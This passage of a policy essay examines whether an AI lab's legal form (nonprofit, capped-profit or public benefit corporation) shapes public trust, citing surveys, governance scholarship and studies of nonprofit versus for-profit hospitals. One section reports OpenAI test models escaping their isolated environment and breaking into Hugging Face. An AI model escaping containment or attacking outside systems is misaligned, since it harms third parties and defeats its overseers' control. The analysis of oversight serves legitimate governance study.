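Machine learning researchers were more likely than the public to know what OpenAI was and that it had just changed its legal form. They trusted it most of the companies in the survey, but its leads over Microsoft, DeepMind and Google were well within the margins of error. Microsoft and Google were ordinary corporations, and DeepMind belonged to one. All four had a strong reputation for AI research, which could explain why researchers trusted them more than Amazon, Apple or Facebook.

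These figures cannot show whether the profit cap reduced trust in OpenAI. Zhang and colleagues had no earlier score from researchers to compare with, and the public's 1.44 came from different people answering a differently worded question. OpenAI scored 1.55 among academics and 1.21 among industry researchers, but only 19 industry researchers rated it, too few to rule out chance as the reason for the gap.

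The researchers trusted some organisations without shareholders far more than any company. Scientific associations scored 2.12, intergovernmental research bodies such as CERN scored 2.08, and the European Union scored 1.98. People who understand the incentives may trust nonprofits more. The scores could also reflect that these bodies had no powerful AI systems to sell or to race with. A scientific association might lose some of that trust if it trained its own chatbot and needed billions of dollars for the next one.

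The public did not share this preference. In a question about managing the development and use of AI, which Zhang and Dafoe asked separately from one about developing it, a non-governmental scientific organisation scored 1.35 and tech companies 1.33. About one person in five had no opinion on the less familiar organisations.

### Experiments that varied something else

There seems to be no published experiment that randomly assigns an AI developer's legal form, although a small one could easily have been missed. The closest is probably a vignette experiment by Prissé, Mussagulova and Ho (2025), *Transparency and Public Communication Foster Trust in AI Companies*. In February 2024, they asked 600 people in Singapore to grade AI companies based on short descriptions, which varied in five respects with three levels each. Each participant graded 40 companies, the first 13 as practice.

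A company with the worst level of every attribute got a grade of about 2.9. Fully explaining how its technology worked added 1.8 points. Foreseeing the technology's benefits for society and taking customers' feedback into account together added 1.5 points. Following international standards instead of the company's own added 0.6, and better technical performance added about 0.1.

All 40 descriptions were of companies, so the experiment cannot show whether a nonprofit would have done better. Two of the features it tested resemble what a legal form is supposed to provide. A PBC commits itself to a benefit for society, and the company that foresaw such benefits but ignored its customers gained 0.7 points. A nonprofit accepts rules it did not write, somewhat like the company that followed international standards, which gained 0.6 points. If people treated legal forms the same way, a lab would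 gain about as much from good intentions as from outside rules, and less than half as much from either as from fully explaining its technology.

That comparison is loose because participants had to accept each description as true, whereas a real lab's statement about its good intentions is only a claim. Grading 40 companies in a row also draws attention to whatever differs between them. Prissé and colleagues recruited through Telegram groups, so their sample was fairly young and included many students.

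A proper test of whether legal form affects trust would need quite a large sample. Judging by the spread of answers in Zhang and Dafoe's survey, researchers would need about 900 people for each legal form to have an 80 per cent chance of detecting a difference of 0.1 points on the same scale. Comparing a nonprofit, a capped-profit company, a public benefit corporation and an ordinary corporation would therefore take about 3,600 people. Lassak and colleagues' experiment on data trustees would have been far too small to detect such a difference.

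### Whom people want in charge of advanced AI

More recent surveys cover who should run or oversee powerful AI, but the choices often don't include nonprofits. *Ensuring the Consent of the Governed* (Sargent, Scott and Caridi-Doyle, 2026) reports a survey of 2,000 American adults, conducted in March and April 2025 for RAND, a research institute. Respondents were first asked how important it was for a responsible entity, such as the US government or a nonprofit organisation, to monitor the most capable systems. On a ten-point scale, 78 per cent chose 6 or more.

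They then asked whom people would trust most to manage and operate such systems. The choices were the US government, a foreign government, private firms, a public-private partnership, a multinational partnership, no oversight, and "none of the above". This question left out the nonprofit option from the earlier one. "None of the above" was the most common answer, and among people who made a more definite choice, over half picked one of the two partnerships.

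Sargent and colleagues interpret "none of the above" as having no opinion. That is probably right for many people, but anyone who wanted a nonprofit or a university in charge had no better option. The result therefore doesn't show how many people would have chosen a nonprofit over a private firm.

Each extra point of importance people gave to monitoring was associated with about 9 per cent lower odds of choosing private firms over "none of the above", and about 23 per cent higher odds of choosing a multinational partnership. People who cared more about monitoring seem to have wanted a body that several parties could watch. This is different from wanting a nonprofit, since a public-private partnership may well include for-profit companies.

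Bryson Gillette's *Opinions on Advanced AI Development* (2025) surveyed 2,000 American adults in the autumn of 2025. Asked who should decide whether and how to develop advanced AI, people most often chose international scientific organisations, national regulators or independent scientific organisations. The technology companies developing it came fourth. When people were asked whom they trusted for guidance on AI safety, researchers at nonprofits were among the leading answers, alongside researchers at universities and international bodies, while one person in five trusted nobody.

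The answers varied with how much people knew about AI. Bryson Gillette tested everyone on what current AI systems can do, and the 15 per cent with the lowest scores trusted university researchers, nonprofit researchers, and the executives and engineers of AI companies about equally. They were also the most willing to let the companies decide. This would fit the idea that people need some knowledge of the industry to prefer nonprofits, though low scorers were also younger and less likely to have a degree. Trusting someone's advice is also a weaker commitment than trusting them to build the technology, and a nonprofit researcher who criticises AI companies has little in common with a nonprofit that runs one.

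Scientists also did well in a 2025 poll by the Cicero Institute. According to Echo Group's *AI Governance Trust Crisis* (2026), scientists and researchers were the group most trusted to develop AI, at 38 per cent, compared with 6 per cent for government. But "scientist" is an occupation rather than a legal form, and many of the best-known AI scientists work for companies.

### How people reacted as OpenAI changed

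After OpenAI's board dismissed Sam Altman and he returned, a majority of Americans said the events increased the need for regulation, according to the AI Policy Institute's *New Poll* from the end of November 2023. The dismissal might have reassured people by showing that a nonprofit could remove the head of a company worth tens of billions of dollars, but Altman's return may have mattered more to them. The institute campaigns for AI regulation, and its poll questions tend to present the case for it.

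The AI Policy Institute's *Poll* surveyed 1,089 registered voters in May 2024, after OpenAI had disbanded its long-term safety team. It found that 52 per cent had an unfavourable view of OpenAI, so at most 48 per cent can have had a favourable one, compared with 54 per cent for Microsoft and 61 per cent for Google. OpenAI was the only one of the three controlled by a nonprofit.

The comparison was hardly fair, because people had just watched demonstrations of OpenAI's new model and read about its disbanded safety team, and had heard nothing similar about Microsoft or Google. But it suggests that nonprofit control did little to protect OpenAI's reputation once people heard something bad about its conduct. When asked directly, 47 per cent said the news about the safety team made them view OpenAI less favourably, and 44 per cent said it made no difference.

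There seem to be no representative polls on OpenAI's later conversion to a PBC. The technology site HackerNoon polled its readers in *Should OpenAI Be Allowed to Become a For-Profit Company?* and got 505 votes. A third said yes, for the greater good; 24 per cent said it set a bad precedent; 10 per cent would accept it only with strict safeguards; and almost a third didn't care. Readers chose whether to vote, and people who read about technology for pleasure may be less wary of technology companies than the general public.

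Echo Group surveyed 137 Americans during the trial of Musk's lawsuit in May 2026 and got a more negative result. Asked for their main concern, 44.5 per cent chose AI companies putting profits ahead of safety, 35 per cent chose too much power in a few hands, and 14 per cent chose a lack of funding for research. With a sample this small, the 44.5 per cent figure could easily be eight points too high or too low. Respondents also had no option to say that OpenAI's change of form was harmless, or that it mattered more than the profits of AI companies in general.

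People do voice worries about profit when they can speak more freely. When YouGov had an AI interviewer ask Americans about the technology, 32 per cent talked about corporate responsibility, a theme that included profit motives as well as transparency and ethics. Slingshot Strategies' *FOCUS POLL* quotes a 75-year-old woman who feared that companies would decide by "what's good for profit, not necessarily what's good for humanity", which is the problem Hansmann described. But for people who dislike the profit motive to trust a lab more because of its legal form, they would also have to know which labs restrict profit and believe that the restriction works.

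In Verasight's *Americans want better AI safety guardrails*, 43 per cent of respondents said that the regulations AI companies had proposed for their own industry were mainly meant to benefit the companies, while only 9 per cent said they were mainly meant to protect the public. People who distrust a company's proposals in this way could be just as suspicious of a public benefit that the company wrote into its own charter.

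### One legal form, different reputations

OpenAI and Anthropic have both been public benefit corporations since October 2025, yet people rate their chatbots differently. On YouGov's 2026 index of AI brands, ChatGPT scored 22.4 for general likability among people who had heard of it, while Claude scored 15.2 and the average for all AI brands was 10.4. These scores are only a rough guide to trust in the labs, because people may like a chatbot without thinking well of its maker or knowing who made it.

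Political loyalties also affect a lab's reputation. In the rankings that Axios (2026) publishes with the Harris Poll, OpenAI's reputation score was one point higher among Republicans than among Democrats in 2024 and 12 points higher in 2026. OpenAI's restructuring may have turned some Democrats against it, but Axios also found widening gaps for Nvidia, Meta and X, none of which had been a nonprofit.

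A company can gain trust without promising to limit its profit, as Google, an ordinary corporation, did with Gemini. Morning Consult's *AI Trust Report 2026* (2026) found that Gemini gained six points of net trust in the United States over the year and was the only leading AI brand to rise consistently. Seven of the ten leading brands lost trust, and xAI fell furthest, by 5.5 points. These losses probably have little to do with any one lab, because Gallup (2026) found that Americans had become less favorable towards AI in general and towards businesses' use of it.

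People do mention conduct. In late February 2026, Anthropic refused to let the US military use its models for mass surveillance of Americans or for fully autonomous weapons, risking a $200 million contract. On the day Anthropic vacated the role, OpenAI announced that it would replace Anthropic, according to Bloomberg's *ChatGPT Backlash Reveals New Pitfalls in Aligning With Trump* (2026). In Change Research's *Voter Views on AI Companies and Military Use* (2026), a March survey of 1,541 registered voters, nearly half sided with Anthropic against Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth.

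A few weeks later, 1,087 adults recorded spoken answers to open questions for Slingshot Strategies' *Americans on AI, in their own words* (2026). Most had little to say when asked whether they had strong feelings about six AI companies, because they could not tell the companies apart. Those who had opinions talked about ethical conduct, privacy and surveillance, and whether a company put profit above the public good. Several praised Anthropic for its stand against the military. One woman in Ohio said, "I don't want an AI maker that will bow down to anybody."

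Some of this praise came after the pollster had described the dispute. A poll on 25 February by ITIF (2026), a technology policy think tank, found that 56 per cent of Americans had heard little or nothing about the dispute, which had not yet peaked. Sympathy for Anthropic over one refusal also did not amount to general confidence in the company. When Verasight asked whom people trusted more to judge whether a model was safe, 30 per cent chose the US government, 14 per cent chose Anthropic, and 56 per cent said they were not familiar enough with the situation to say.

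Legal form could still have had an indirect effect. A PBC's directors have more freedom to turn down a lucrative contract, and that freedom may have made it easier for Anthropic to refuse, which people then admired. But OpenAI's directors had the same freedom and took the contract, and few of the people who admired Anthropic are likely to have connected its refusal to its legal form.

### What people know about public benefit corporations

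A lab's legal form can only affect people's trust if they know about it, and many people have not heard of the lab itself. Alvarez, Clark and Halsey (2026), in *What Do Americans Know About Big Tech and AI Companies?*, showed 2,187 registered voters a list of technology companies in March 2026 and asked which they had heard of. Of these voters, 96 per cent had heard of Google, 74 per cent of OpenAI, 47 per cent of Anthropic and 15 per cent of xAI. Only 1.8 per cent claimed to know a company that the researchers had made up, so people were not just ticking every box.

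At most 47 per cent of voters could have trusted Anthropic more for being a PBC, since only that share recognised its name. The true share must be much smaller, because people can recognise the name without knowing who may take the company's profits. Anthropic's dispute with the government was in the news at the time, which probably raised awareness of the company. Awareness was also 20 points higher among Democrats than among Republicans, so any extra trust due to its legal form would have come disproportionately from Democrats.

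There seems to be little direct evidence on how many people know what a PBC is. The New Haven poll is discouraging because most residents were wrong about the legal form of the university in the middle of their town, even though "nonprofit" is a far more familiar term. News coverage gives readers little help. Bloomberg printed the company's name as "Anthropic PBC", but readers can't learn from the abbreviation what the legal form requires.

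People may also confuse PBC status with B Corp certification, which the nonprofit B Lab awards to companies that meet its standards. A company can become a PBC without meeting any such standards. Anyone who confuses the two will think that an outsider has checked the lab's behaviour.

It is also unclear how the words "public benefit corporation" affect trust in an AI lab. The best guide is Lee, Bolton and Winterich's research on for-profit social ventures, which suggests that the label could backfire for a lab that talks constantly about its mission, though customers who only want a reliable chatbot might not mind. But the notepads sold in those experiments gave buyers no reason to worry about safety, so the findings may not apply to AI labs.

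If the label did raise trust, the effect might reach beyond the lab's own customers. *Public Opinion and The Rise of Digital Minds* (Bullock, Pauketat and colleagues, 2025) found, in a nationally representative American survey from 2023, that people who trusted AI companies more were less inclined to support slowing or banning advanced AI. Zhang and Dafoe, by contrast, had found no link between trust in particular organisations and support for developing AI. Both results are correlations, and opposing AI is different from wanting it regulated. Still, a label that reassured people without changing what a lab does could weaken support for regulation, which outsiders can enforce, when only shareholders can enforce the duty to the public that comes with the label.

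## Where the comparison between data custody and AI development fails

Someone who knows an AI lab's legal form could still misjudge the lab by treating it like a hospital that holds medical records. Outsiders cannot see most of what either organisation does, which is where contract failure begins. But a lab can harm different people, works under fewer rules, and needs far more skill and money. Some of these differences make nonprofit status more valuable in a lab than in a data custodian, while others make it less effective.

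### Harm to people who never chose the lab

When a custodian sells a medical record, most of the harm falls on the patient who provided it, although genetic data can also expose relatives. The patient usually had a choice about sharing the data and often gets a later chance to withdraw it. 23andMe's customers, for example, could have their data deleted before the sale.

An AI lab can harm people who have never used its products. In July 2026 OpenAI disclosed that models it was testing had escaped their isolated environment and broken into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. Hugging Face could not have protected itself by declining to use ChatGPT. According to Not For Private Gain (2026), an update from the campaign behind the 2025 open letters, around 700 AI agents took part. OpenAI realised its models were responsible only after Hugging Face had made the attack public.

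Anthropic gives this kind of harm as its main reason for creating its trust. Anthropic's *The Long-Term Benefit Trust* argues that customers, workers and suppliers can bargain with a company over the harm it does them, but the general public cannot because it has no contract with the company. The greater the harm to people without such contracts, the less Anthropic expects ordinary corporate governance to protect them.

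In Hansmann's theory, the people at risk are buyers or donors, but AI development can also harm people who never deal with a lab. In Glaeser and Shleifer's model, a founder accepts the non-distribution constraint because customers will pay more for the assurance. People who aren't customers can't pay a lab to accept such a constraint, or punish it by taking their business elsewhere. The public therefore needs restraint from a lab more than patients need it from a custodian, but the lab has less commercial reason to offer it.

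### Losses too large to pay for

Nobody can make a leaked record secret again, but the damage is mostly limited to the people in the database, and a large custodian can often compensate them. A lab can withdraw a model that runs on its own servers, but it cannot recall a model once it has published the files or thieves have copied them.

The size of the possible harm also changes the incentives. Suppose a lab worth $100 billion could earn $10 billion from a launch that has a 5 per cent chance of causing $1 trillion of damage. The public's expected loss is $50 billion. But the shareholders can lose no more than the company is worth, so their expected loss is $5 billion, and they do better by launching. In the inequality for misuse, sV > pL, L therefore cannot exceed the company's value, however large the harm.

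Heavier fines can't fix this, because a company can't pay more than it has. It would help if the decision-makers had no claim on the $10 billion, and nonprofit status is meant to ensure that. But they would still have to care about the public's $50 billion, and the non-distribution constraint can't make them care.

### Standards that someone else wrote

American health privacy law restricts what any hospital may do with records, nonprofit or not, and an ethics committee usually has to approve research on identifiable patients. Where these rules apply, patients depend less on the custodian's legal form, though consumer genetic-testing companies mostly fall outside the health privacy law. Similarly, Hwang and Lund (2025) argue in *Purpose and Nonprofit Enterprise* that families have less need to treat nonprofit status as a sign of good care now that rating and accreditation agencies assess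 hospitals and nursing homes. They also doubt that many people pay attention to nonprofit status.

AI labs mostly write their own standards. *From Disclosure to Self-Referential Opacity* (2026) points out that, under their voluntary commitments, labs define safety, test themselves against that definition and interpret the results. *Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, 2026) argues that AI systems get less rigorous outside scrutiny than consumer products, company accounts or the food supply.

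New laws have partly filled this gap by building on the labs' own documents. GovAI's *Anthropic’s RSP v3.0* describes the labs' safety frameworks as a foundation for California's SB 53, New York's RAISE Act and the European Union's AI Act. Under SB 53, California can fine OpenAI for breaking the framework it publishes to comply with the law. Such fines give labs a reason to promise less. OpenAI wrote a new framework to comply with SB 53 in May 2026, and Not For Private Gain considers it weaker than the company's older one. The older framework covers models that OpenAI uses internally, while the new one largely covers models it releases.

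### Why AI could make legal form matter more

These differences are a serious argument for carrying trust in nonprofits over to AI labs. On Hansmann's theory, legal form is most useful where people can check the least. A patient can ask for a copy of their record or complain to a regulator, but an outsider cannot see a lab's unreleased models, its failed tests or the pressure on its safety staff. If contract failure justifies nonprofit hospitals, it should therefore justify nonprofit AI labs even more. More openness would only partly help, because labs have good reasons to keep some of this information confidential, as Brundage and colleagues accept.

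The law professors Moran Ofir and Ronit Levine-Schnur reach a similar conclusion with a different argument in *Why the Organizational Form of Corporations Matters for AI Governance* (CLS Blue Sky Blog, 2026). They compare AI models to universities and public libraries, which produce or share knowledge and usually cannot distribute profits. They recommend genuine nonprofit governance, citing Apertus, an open language model built by two Swiss universities and the national supercomputing centre.

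The argument is persuasive if the main danger is greed and a lab can afford to be a true nonprofit, but both conditions are doubtful.

### Honest mistakes

In *Aligned Structuring of AI Startups*, the legal scholar Gad Weiss distinguishes two ways managers can harm society. They may profit from doing so, which he calls a conflict problem, or they may mean well but misjudge the risk, which he calls a competence problem. Putting disinterested people in charge reduces only the conflict problem.

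Good intentions are often enough for a data custodian. It can choose not to sell records, and the ways to protect them, such as encryption and limits on access, are well known. A charity that lacks the skill to use these methods can hire a company that has it. An AI lab can't do the same, because nobody yet has a proven method of making its most capable models safe.

Putting outsiders in charge might make mistakes more likely. Weiss argues that founders nearly always understand their technology better than outside directors do. If founders correctly report that a feature is safe, directors who suspect them of greed may block it anyway. He contrasts an AI system that controls nuclear missiles, where the dangers are obvious and the difficulty is technical, with one that picks music, where the technology is simple and the effects on culture are hard to foresee. Directors with a public policy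 background would be more useful for the music system.

But a founder's knowledge protects the public only if the founder acts on it, and outsiders can find it hard to tell whether a failure to act came from a mistake or a conflict of interest. Before the Hugging Face attack, OpenAI's staff had linked suspicious activity to one of the company's tests and advised that stopping the test "was not required". They may have misread the evidence, or they may have been reluctant to interrupt valuable work, and nonprofit control could have helped only in the second case.

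A lab can try to get both independence and skill. In September 2026 the OpenAI Foundation appointed the AI safety researcher Paul Christiano, making him the second of its directors who does not sit on the company's board, according to *OpenAI Report Card*, a critical review of the restructuring. Fan and Nguyen go further and propose amending corporate law to require a safety committee on the board of every AI startup, whatever its legal form.

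### Investors' money and investors' influence

One or two rich donors can fund a data custodian, but probably not a leading AI lab. The nonprofit TTAM bought 23andMe for $305 million, while Anthropic raised more than 260 times as much in its public offering.

OpenAI gave up the pure nonprofit form because it needed more capital. In 2019 it estimated that it would have to raise about $10 billion, and by the end of 2024 it was citing the hundreds of billions that major companies were investing in AI (OpenAI, 2024). Jones adds in *Public Benefit and Private Profit* that OpenAI's early success made donations harder to get, because potential donors could now invest in its for-profit competitors instead. A charity that stores medical records seldom has to compete with investment opportunities for its donors' money.

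A lab that needs so much capital usually ends up as a hybrid, with a public mission and private investors. Ofir and Levine-Schnur think hybrids have the weaknesses of both nonprofits and for-profits. The nonprofit part supplies a good reputation and the for-profit part supplies the money, but neither effectively restrains the other.

Weiss shows how investors could influence a lab's decisions without having any votes. Suppose a new product would be worth 5 units to society now, or 15 with an extra safety feature. The lab's main investor threatens to let it go bankrupt unless it releases the product now. Directors who care only about society will release it without the feature, because 5 is better than nothing. The public loses 10 units even though every director acted in good faith. If the product would be worth −5 without the feature and 5 with it, the same directors would let the company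 fail, and the public would lose 5 units.

The example holds only if the lab has no other source of funding. A lab that can sell shares to the public depends less on any one investor, though its new shareholders will also want a return.

A profit cap may not help much either. Large technology companies often invest in AI startups to get early access to their models or to sell them computing power, and a cap on returns limits neither benefit. Weiss also expects investors with capped returns to resist safety spending that pays off late, because they gain less from future growth. OpenAI's first cap was probably too high to have this effect.

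The record of such hybrids is short. Fortune (2026) counts only three companies that have ever given guardians of a mission the power to override investors. One failed, one had already been through a crisis, and the third, Anthropic, had just filed to go public. Hwang and Lund are more optimistic because they count a wider group of companies, including Carlsberg and Novo Nordisk, which have done well with outside shareholders and a foundation in control. But the people guarding an AI lab's mission may have to hold back its most profitable product, which Carlsberg's foundation seldom has to do.

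### Restraint when others carry on

A biobank that refuses to sell its records protects the people in them whatever other biobanks do, but a lab that holds back a dangerous model does not protect anyone from a dangerous model that a rival releases.

Anthropic used this reasoning in February 2026, when it dropped a commitment from its Responsible Scaling Policy, which Anthropic (2026) calls a voluntary framework. The first version of the policy had committed it to pausing development if it could not put adequate protections in place. Anthropic argued in the new policy that if one lab paused and others did not, "the developers with the weakest protections would set the pace", as quoted in PC Gamer's *Anthropic ditches its defining safety promise to pause dangerous AI development*, and the lab that paused would lose its ability to do safety research.

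The argument that one lab pausing alone would make the public less safe is weaker than it first appears. Suppose four labs each have an independent 10 per cent chance of causing a disaster. The chance that at least one of them does is about 34 per cent. If one lab stops and the others carry on as before, that chance falls to about 27 per cent. The pause makes the public less safe only if it raises the risk from each of the other three labs above about 13 per cent. That could happen if the lab that paused had been setting an example or doing research that made the others safer. Anthropic believes it does both, and it has a financial interest in believing so.

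Competition leaves room for some delay. Beaumont (2026) reported in *OpenAI delays latest model over security concerns* that OpenAI paused the training of its most advanced models in September 2026 and then postponed the release of one, GPT-6.1 Astra, over safety concerns. Other labs' leaders were also calling for a slowdown at the time, which probably made the delay easier.

The argument from competition is about how much good a restrained lab can do, not whether the lab is honest. Someone could reasonably trust a nonprofit lab to keep its word and still doubt that its restraint would make the world much safer. A data custodian, by contrast, protects patients simply by keeping its word.

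### Two promises and who could check them

Suppose a nonprofit promises to use medical records only for diabetes research, and an AI lab promises to delay any model that is unsafe.

| | Records for diabetes research only | Delay of any unsafe model |
|---|---|---|
| What would break it | A study of another disease, or a sale | Releasing a model that failed its tests, or making the tests easier |
| What an auditor would need | Access logs, contracts, ethics approvals | Test results, the model itself, records of the decision |
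| Who could look | Ethics committee, privacy regulator, hired auditor | The lab's own board or trust, government testers the lab admits, an attorney general in some cases |
| How the promise can change | Usually new consent, or an ethics committee's permission | Usually a new version of the lab's policy |
| Remedy | Stopping the research, returning or deleting data, fines, sometimes compensation | Halting the release beforehand; withdrawal or fines afterwards |

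People can break the first promise for years without anyone noticing. In the 1990s, members of the Havasupai tribe gave blood to researchers at Arizona State University, believing it was for diabetes research. Researchers also used the blood to study schizophrenia, inbreeding and the tribe's origins. A member of the tribe found out in 2003 at a doctoral student's presentation. The consent form was broader than the donors understood, but in 2010 the university agreed to pay $700,000 and return the remaining samples.

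The university had no owners who could profit, so the non-distribution constraint did not protect the tribe. It helped the tribe that a layperson could tell schizophrenia from diabetes, and that the university still had something to give back. Nonprofit status can even weaken a remedy, because the Federal Trade Commission, which acts against American companies that break their privacy promises, has little authority over charities.

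The lab's promise is hard to assess because it depends on what counts as "unsafe". When OpenAI postponed GPT-6.1 Astra, its head of safety systems said that the model "didn't quite meet the bar", but OpenAI sets that bar. It had already classed its forthcoming Astra model as having critical cyber capabilities, the highest level in its older framework. According to Not For Private Gain, that framework did not yet specify any safeguards for models at that level.

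The OpenAI Foundation's safety committee can delay models, and its chair, Zico Kolter, testified during Musk's lawsuit that it had formally asked for two delays and met no resistance. This is some of the best evidence that nonprofit control still matters at OpenAI. But the public learned of these requests only because of the lawsuit, and does not know when or why the committee made them. The committee consists of part-time directors, and Not For Private Gain found no public sign that it had any staff of its own.

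Outside auditors could do part of this work. Brundage and colleagues propose four levels of audit. At each higher level, auditors get more access and rely less on the company's claims. The lowest level matches the best current practice. An auditor could rule out serious deception by the lab only at the highest level, and the top two levels are not yet feasible. For now, an auditor could confirm that a lab ran the tests it described, but could not rule out that it had hidden something important.

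The remedies are also weaker. Under SB 53 a fine can't exceed $1 million per violation, negligible for a company of OpenAI's size, and the money would not go to anyone the model had harmed. The lab's promise therefore matters most before the release, when someone inside can still say no. Legal form is important then because it determines whether people who want the launch to go ahead can dismiss that person.

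### Who can judge a lab's structure

Few people can judge whether a corporate structure like OpenAI's or Anthropic's works. Users see little beyond the product. Machine learning researchers understand the technology, but they don't necessarily know who can remove a director. Those whom Zhang and colleagues surveyed in 2019 trusted OpenAI about as much as Microsoft.

Investors have the best reason to read the documents closely, and they have lawyers to help them. But they want to know whether the mission could reduce their returns. If they are comfortable with a safety trust, it may be because they do not expect it to reduce those returns.

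Attorneys general can demand records that nobody else sees, though Weiss quotes other scholars who say that these offices have few resources and often enforce charity law weakly. They do best with events that anyone can understand. In 2002 Pennsylvania's attorney general went to court to stop the charitable trust that controls Hershey from selling the company, and the trust gave up a $12.5 billion offer. He could challenge the sale without technical expertise, but an attorney general who wants to challenge the release of a model has to understand the model or find someone independent who does.

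Specialists who score the labs can also give too much credit to formal arrangements. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025) gave Anthropic 75 per cent for having oversight bodies outside its board, because of its trust. In the passages it quotes from Anthropic's policy, the company promises to consult the trust about changes to the policy and to tell it about a decision to deploy a model before going ahead, but neither promise gives the trustees the power to stop the deployment.

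Experts also disagree about whether corporate structure helps explain why Anthropic resisted the US military's demands. LexBlog published an argument that Anthropic resisted because of its leaders' convictions, since OpenAI had the more elaborate structure and did not visibly resist. Bloomberg Government's *Anthropic, Pentagon Standoff Shows Why AI Company Design Matters* suggests that differences in the two companies' governance may have mattered. One dispute involving two companies is too little evidence to prove either view.

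The philosopher Alvin Goldman's *Experts: Which Ones Should You Trust?* (2001) lists five kinds of evidence a novice can use to choose between experts: their arguments, whether other experts agree, their credentials, their interests and biases, and their track records. A lab's legal form is evidence only about its interests, so even a perfect nonprofit structure doesn't show a novice whether the lab's staff are good at making models safe.

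People may also make poor use of what they learn about an adviser's financial interests. In a 2005 experiment by Daylian Cain, George Loewenstein and Don Moore, participants saw a jar of coins from a distance and guessed the coins' value with help from advisers who had seen the jar up close. Some advisers earned more if the guess was high. When those advisers had to disclose this, they exaggerated more, and participants did not discount the advice enough to make up for it. Telling users that a lab's owners can take its profits might therefore do little to protect them.

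Goldman thought a novice's best evidence about an expert might be the expert's track record, because people who could not have predicted an eclipse can still see whether it happens on the day an astronomer named. A data custodian's record is fairly easy to judge this way, at least once its breaches come to light, but an AI lab's is harder to judge because a lab that has avoided a disaster may have been careful or only lucky.

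## Whether legal form predicts how an organisation behaves

Track records are easier to compare where thousands of organisations do the same work under different legal forms. American hospitals and nursing homes have operated for decades as both nonprofits and for-profit companies, and researchers can count how many patients die or come to harm in each. If nonprofit status makes organisations more trustworthy when outsiders cannot check their work, the effect should appear in those counts.

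### Deaths in nonprofit and for-profit hospitals

Herrera, Rada and colleagues (2014), in *Does Ownership Matter?*, summarised nine systematic reviews of how ownership affects health care and judged only one reliable. In a pooled analysis of 14 American studies, patients were 2 per cent more likely to die at for-profit hospitals than at nonprofit ones (relative risk 1.020, 95 per cent confidence interval 1.003 to 1.038). If 100 of every 1,000 patients died at nonprofit hospitals, about 102 would die at for-profit ones. Patients at for-profit dialysis centres were 9 per cent more likely to die than those at nonprofit centres. For-profit hospitals also received 19 per cent more for care.

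Another review that Herrera and colleagues included counted 25 studies of hospital deaths. One favoured nonprofits, one favoured for-profits and 23 found no significant difference. These results are compatible with a 2 per cent difference, which is too small for most single studies to detect. But a difference that small could also arise if for-profit hospitals treated slightly sicker patients.

McHugh, Lasater and colleagues (2026), in *Patient Outcomes and Nurse Understaffing in For-Profit Hospitals*, found larger differences between 143 for-profit and 798 nonprofit hospitals, using data from 2024. They adjusted for patients' illnesses and for hospitals' size, location and teaching status. The share of patients who died within 30 days was still higher at for-profit hospitals, by 0.48 percentage points after surgery and by 1.13 points for medical conditions such as pneumonia and stroke.

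Nursing seems to account for some of this. At for-profit hospitals 71 per cent of nurses said staffing was unsafe, compared with 54 per cent at nonprofits, and McHugh and colleagues attribute 40 to 45 per cent of the extra deaths to staffing. That fits Glaeser and Shleifer's model, since patients can't easily see in advance how many nurses will be on at night. The for-profit hospitals had an average operating margin of 6.9 per cent, while the nonprofits averaged a loss of 1.8 per cent. The staffing estimate could be wrong if something unmeasured affected both staffing and deaths, and nurses who dislike their hospital for other reasons may also call its staffing unsafe.

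Even large average differences can be a poor guide to any one hospital. McHugh and colleagues scored staffing from 0 to 4, and nonprofits averaged 2.4 and for-profits 2.0. If the scores follow a bell curve with the spread they report, a randomly chosen for-profit hospital would outscore a randomly chosen nonprofit about one time in five. It would have a lower hospital-wide death rate about two times in five, so choosing by legal form alone would be only a little better than choosing at random.

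Not every measure favours nonprofits, either. *Hospital Financial Structure and Unplanned Rehospitalization Following Acute Myocardial Infarction* found that slightly fewer heart-attack patients died during their first stay at for-profit hospitals (6.26 per cent against 6.53), but more of them had to return within 30 days.

### Whether ownership causes the difference

Part of any gap between nonprofit and for-profit providers may come from differences between their patients. In *Confounders of mortality and hospitalization rate calculations*, dialysis patients at nonprofit centres had 5 per cent fewer hospital admissions before any adjustment. Adjusting for age, race, sex and time on dialysis reduced the difference to 4 per cent. It disappeared after further adjustment for region, how long the centre had had its owner, and whether patients had seen a kidney specialist before starting dialysis.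 People who saw a specialist early may arrive in better health, whichever centre treats them. But many patients' records lacked this information, and the sample shrank from about 400,000 to 277,000, so some of the change may come from comparing different people.

The evidence on nursing homes is more consistent. *Observational Evidence of For-Profit Delivery and Inferior Nursing Home Care* (Ronald, McGregor and colleagues, 2016) describes a meta-analysis of 82 studies. All statistically significant results favoured nonprofit or public homes in 40 of the studies, and for-profit homes in three. Nonprofit and public homes had about 11 per cent more or better-qualified staff, and their residents had lower odds of pressure ulcers (odds ratio 0.91). They also did better on physical restraints and inspectors' findings, but those differences could have been due to chance.

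Two American studies that Ronald and colleagues discuss used distance to get around the selection problem. Families tend to choose a nearby home, so someone who lives much closer to a nonprofit home than to a for-profit one is more likely to enter it, regardless of their health. Comparing people by relative distance therefore works somewhat like a lottery. The studies covered almost 14,000 homes, and both found that for-profit ownership led to more hospital admissions. One also found that it worsened pain, mobility and everyday functioning. The method would mislead if nonprofit homes tended to be in healthier neighbourhoods, but it gives better evidence of causation than simply comparing residents.

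Nursing homes that change their legal form are another test, and are closer to OpenAI's history. In the United States and Sweden, some measures of quality fell after homes became for-profit. Homes that became nonprofit improved, but the improvement started before they converted, so the new form can't have caused all of it. Perhaps owners who want to run a nonprofit had already begun to run the home better. Hospitals that moved from public to private ownership also tended to give worse care and make higher profits, according to the University of Oxford's *New study links hospital privatisation to worse patient care*, but this is evidence about public ownership rather than nonprofit status.

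An Australian study, *Association of long-term care facility ownership and location on residents' mortality*, found that residents of for-profit homes had a 13 per cent higher risk of death in cities and a 17 per cent higher risk in inner regional areas. This result is harder to interpret because those residents were no more likely to receive emergency care or have an unplanned hospital stay, though neglect might be expected to make both more likely. For-profit homes might have called for help too seldom, or taken in frailer people.

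On balance, nonprofit ownership probably improves care somewhat, more clearly in nursing homes than in hospitals. Nursing home residents are often too frail to complain or move out, so this is roughly where Hansmann's theory predicts the largest difference.

### Whether nonprofit hospitals protect data better

The evidence on data is much thinner. McGlave, Nikpay and colleagues (2023), in *Characteristics of short-term acute care hospitals that experienced a ransomware attack*, studied 163 American hospitals hit between 2016 and 2021 by ransomware, which locks files until the victim pays. Nonprofits made up 77.3 per cent of these hospitals and 86.0 per cent of the 4,368 others. On those figures, attackers hit about 3.2 per cent of nonprofits and 5.7 per cent of the rest.

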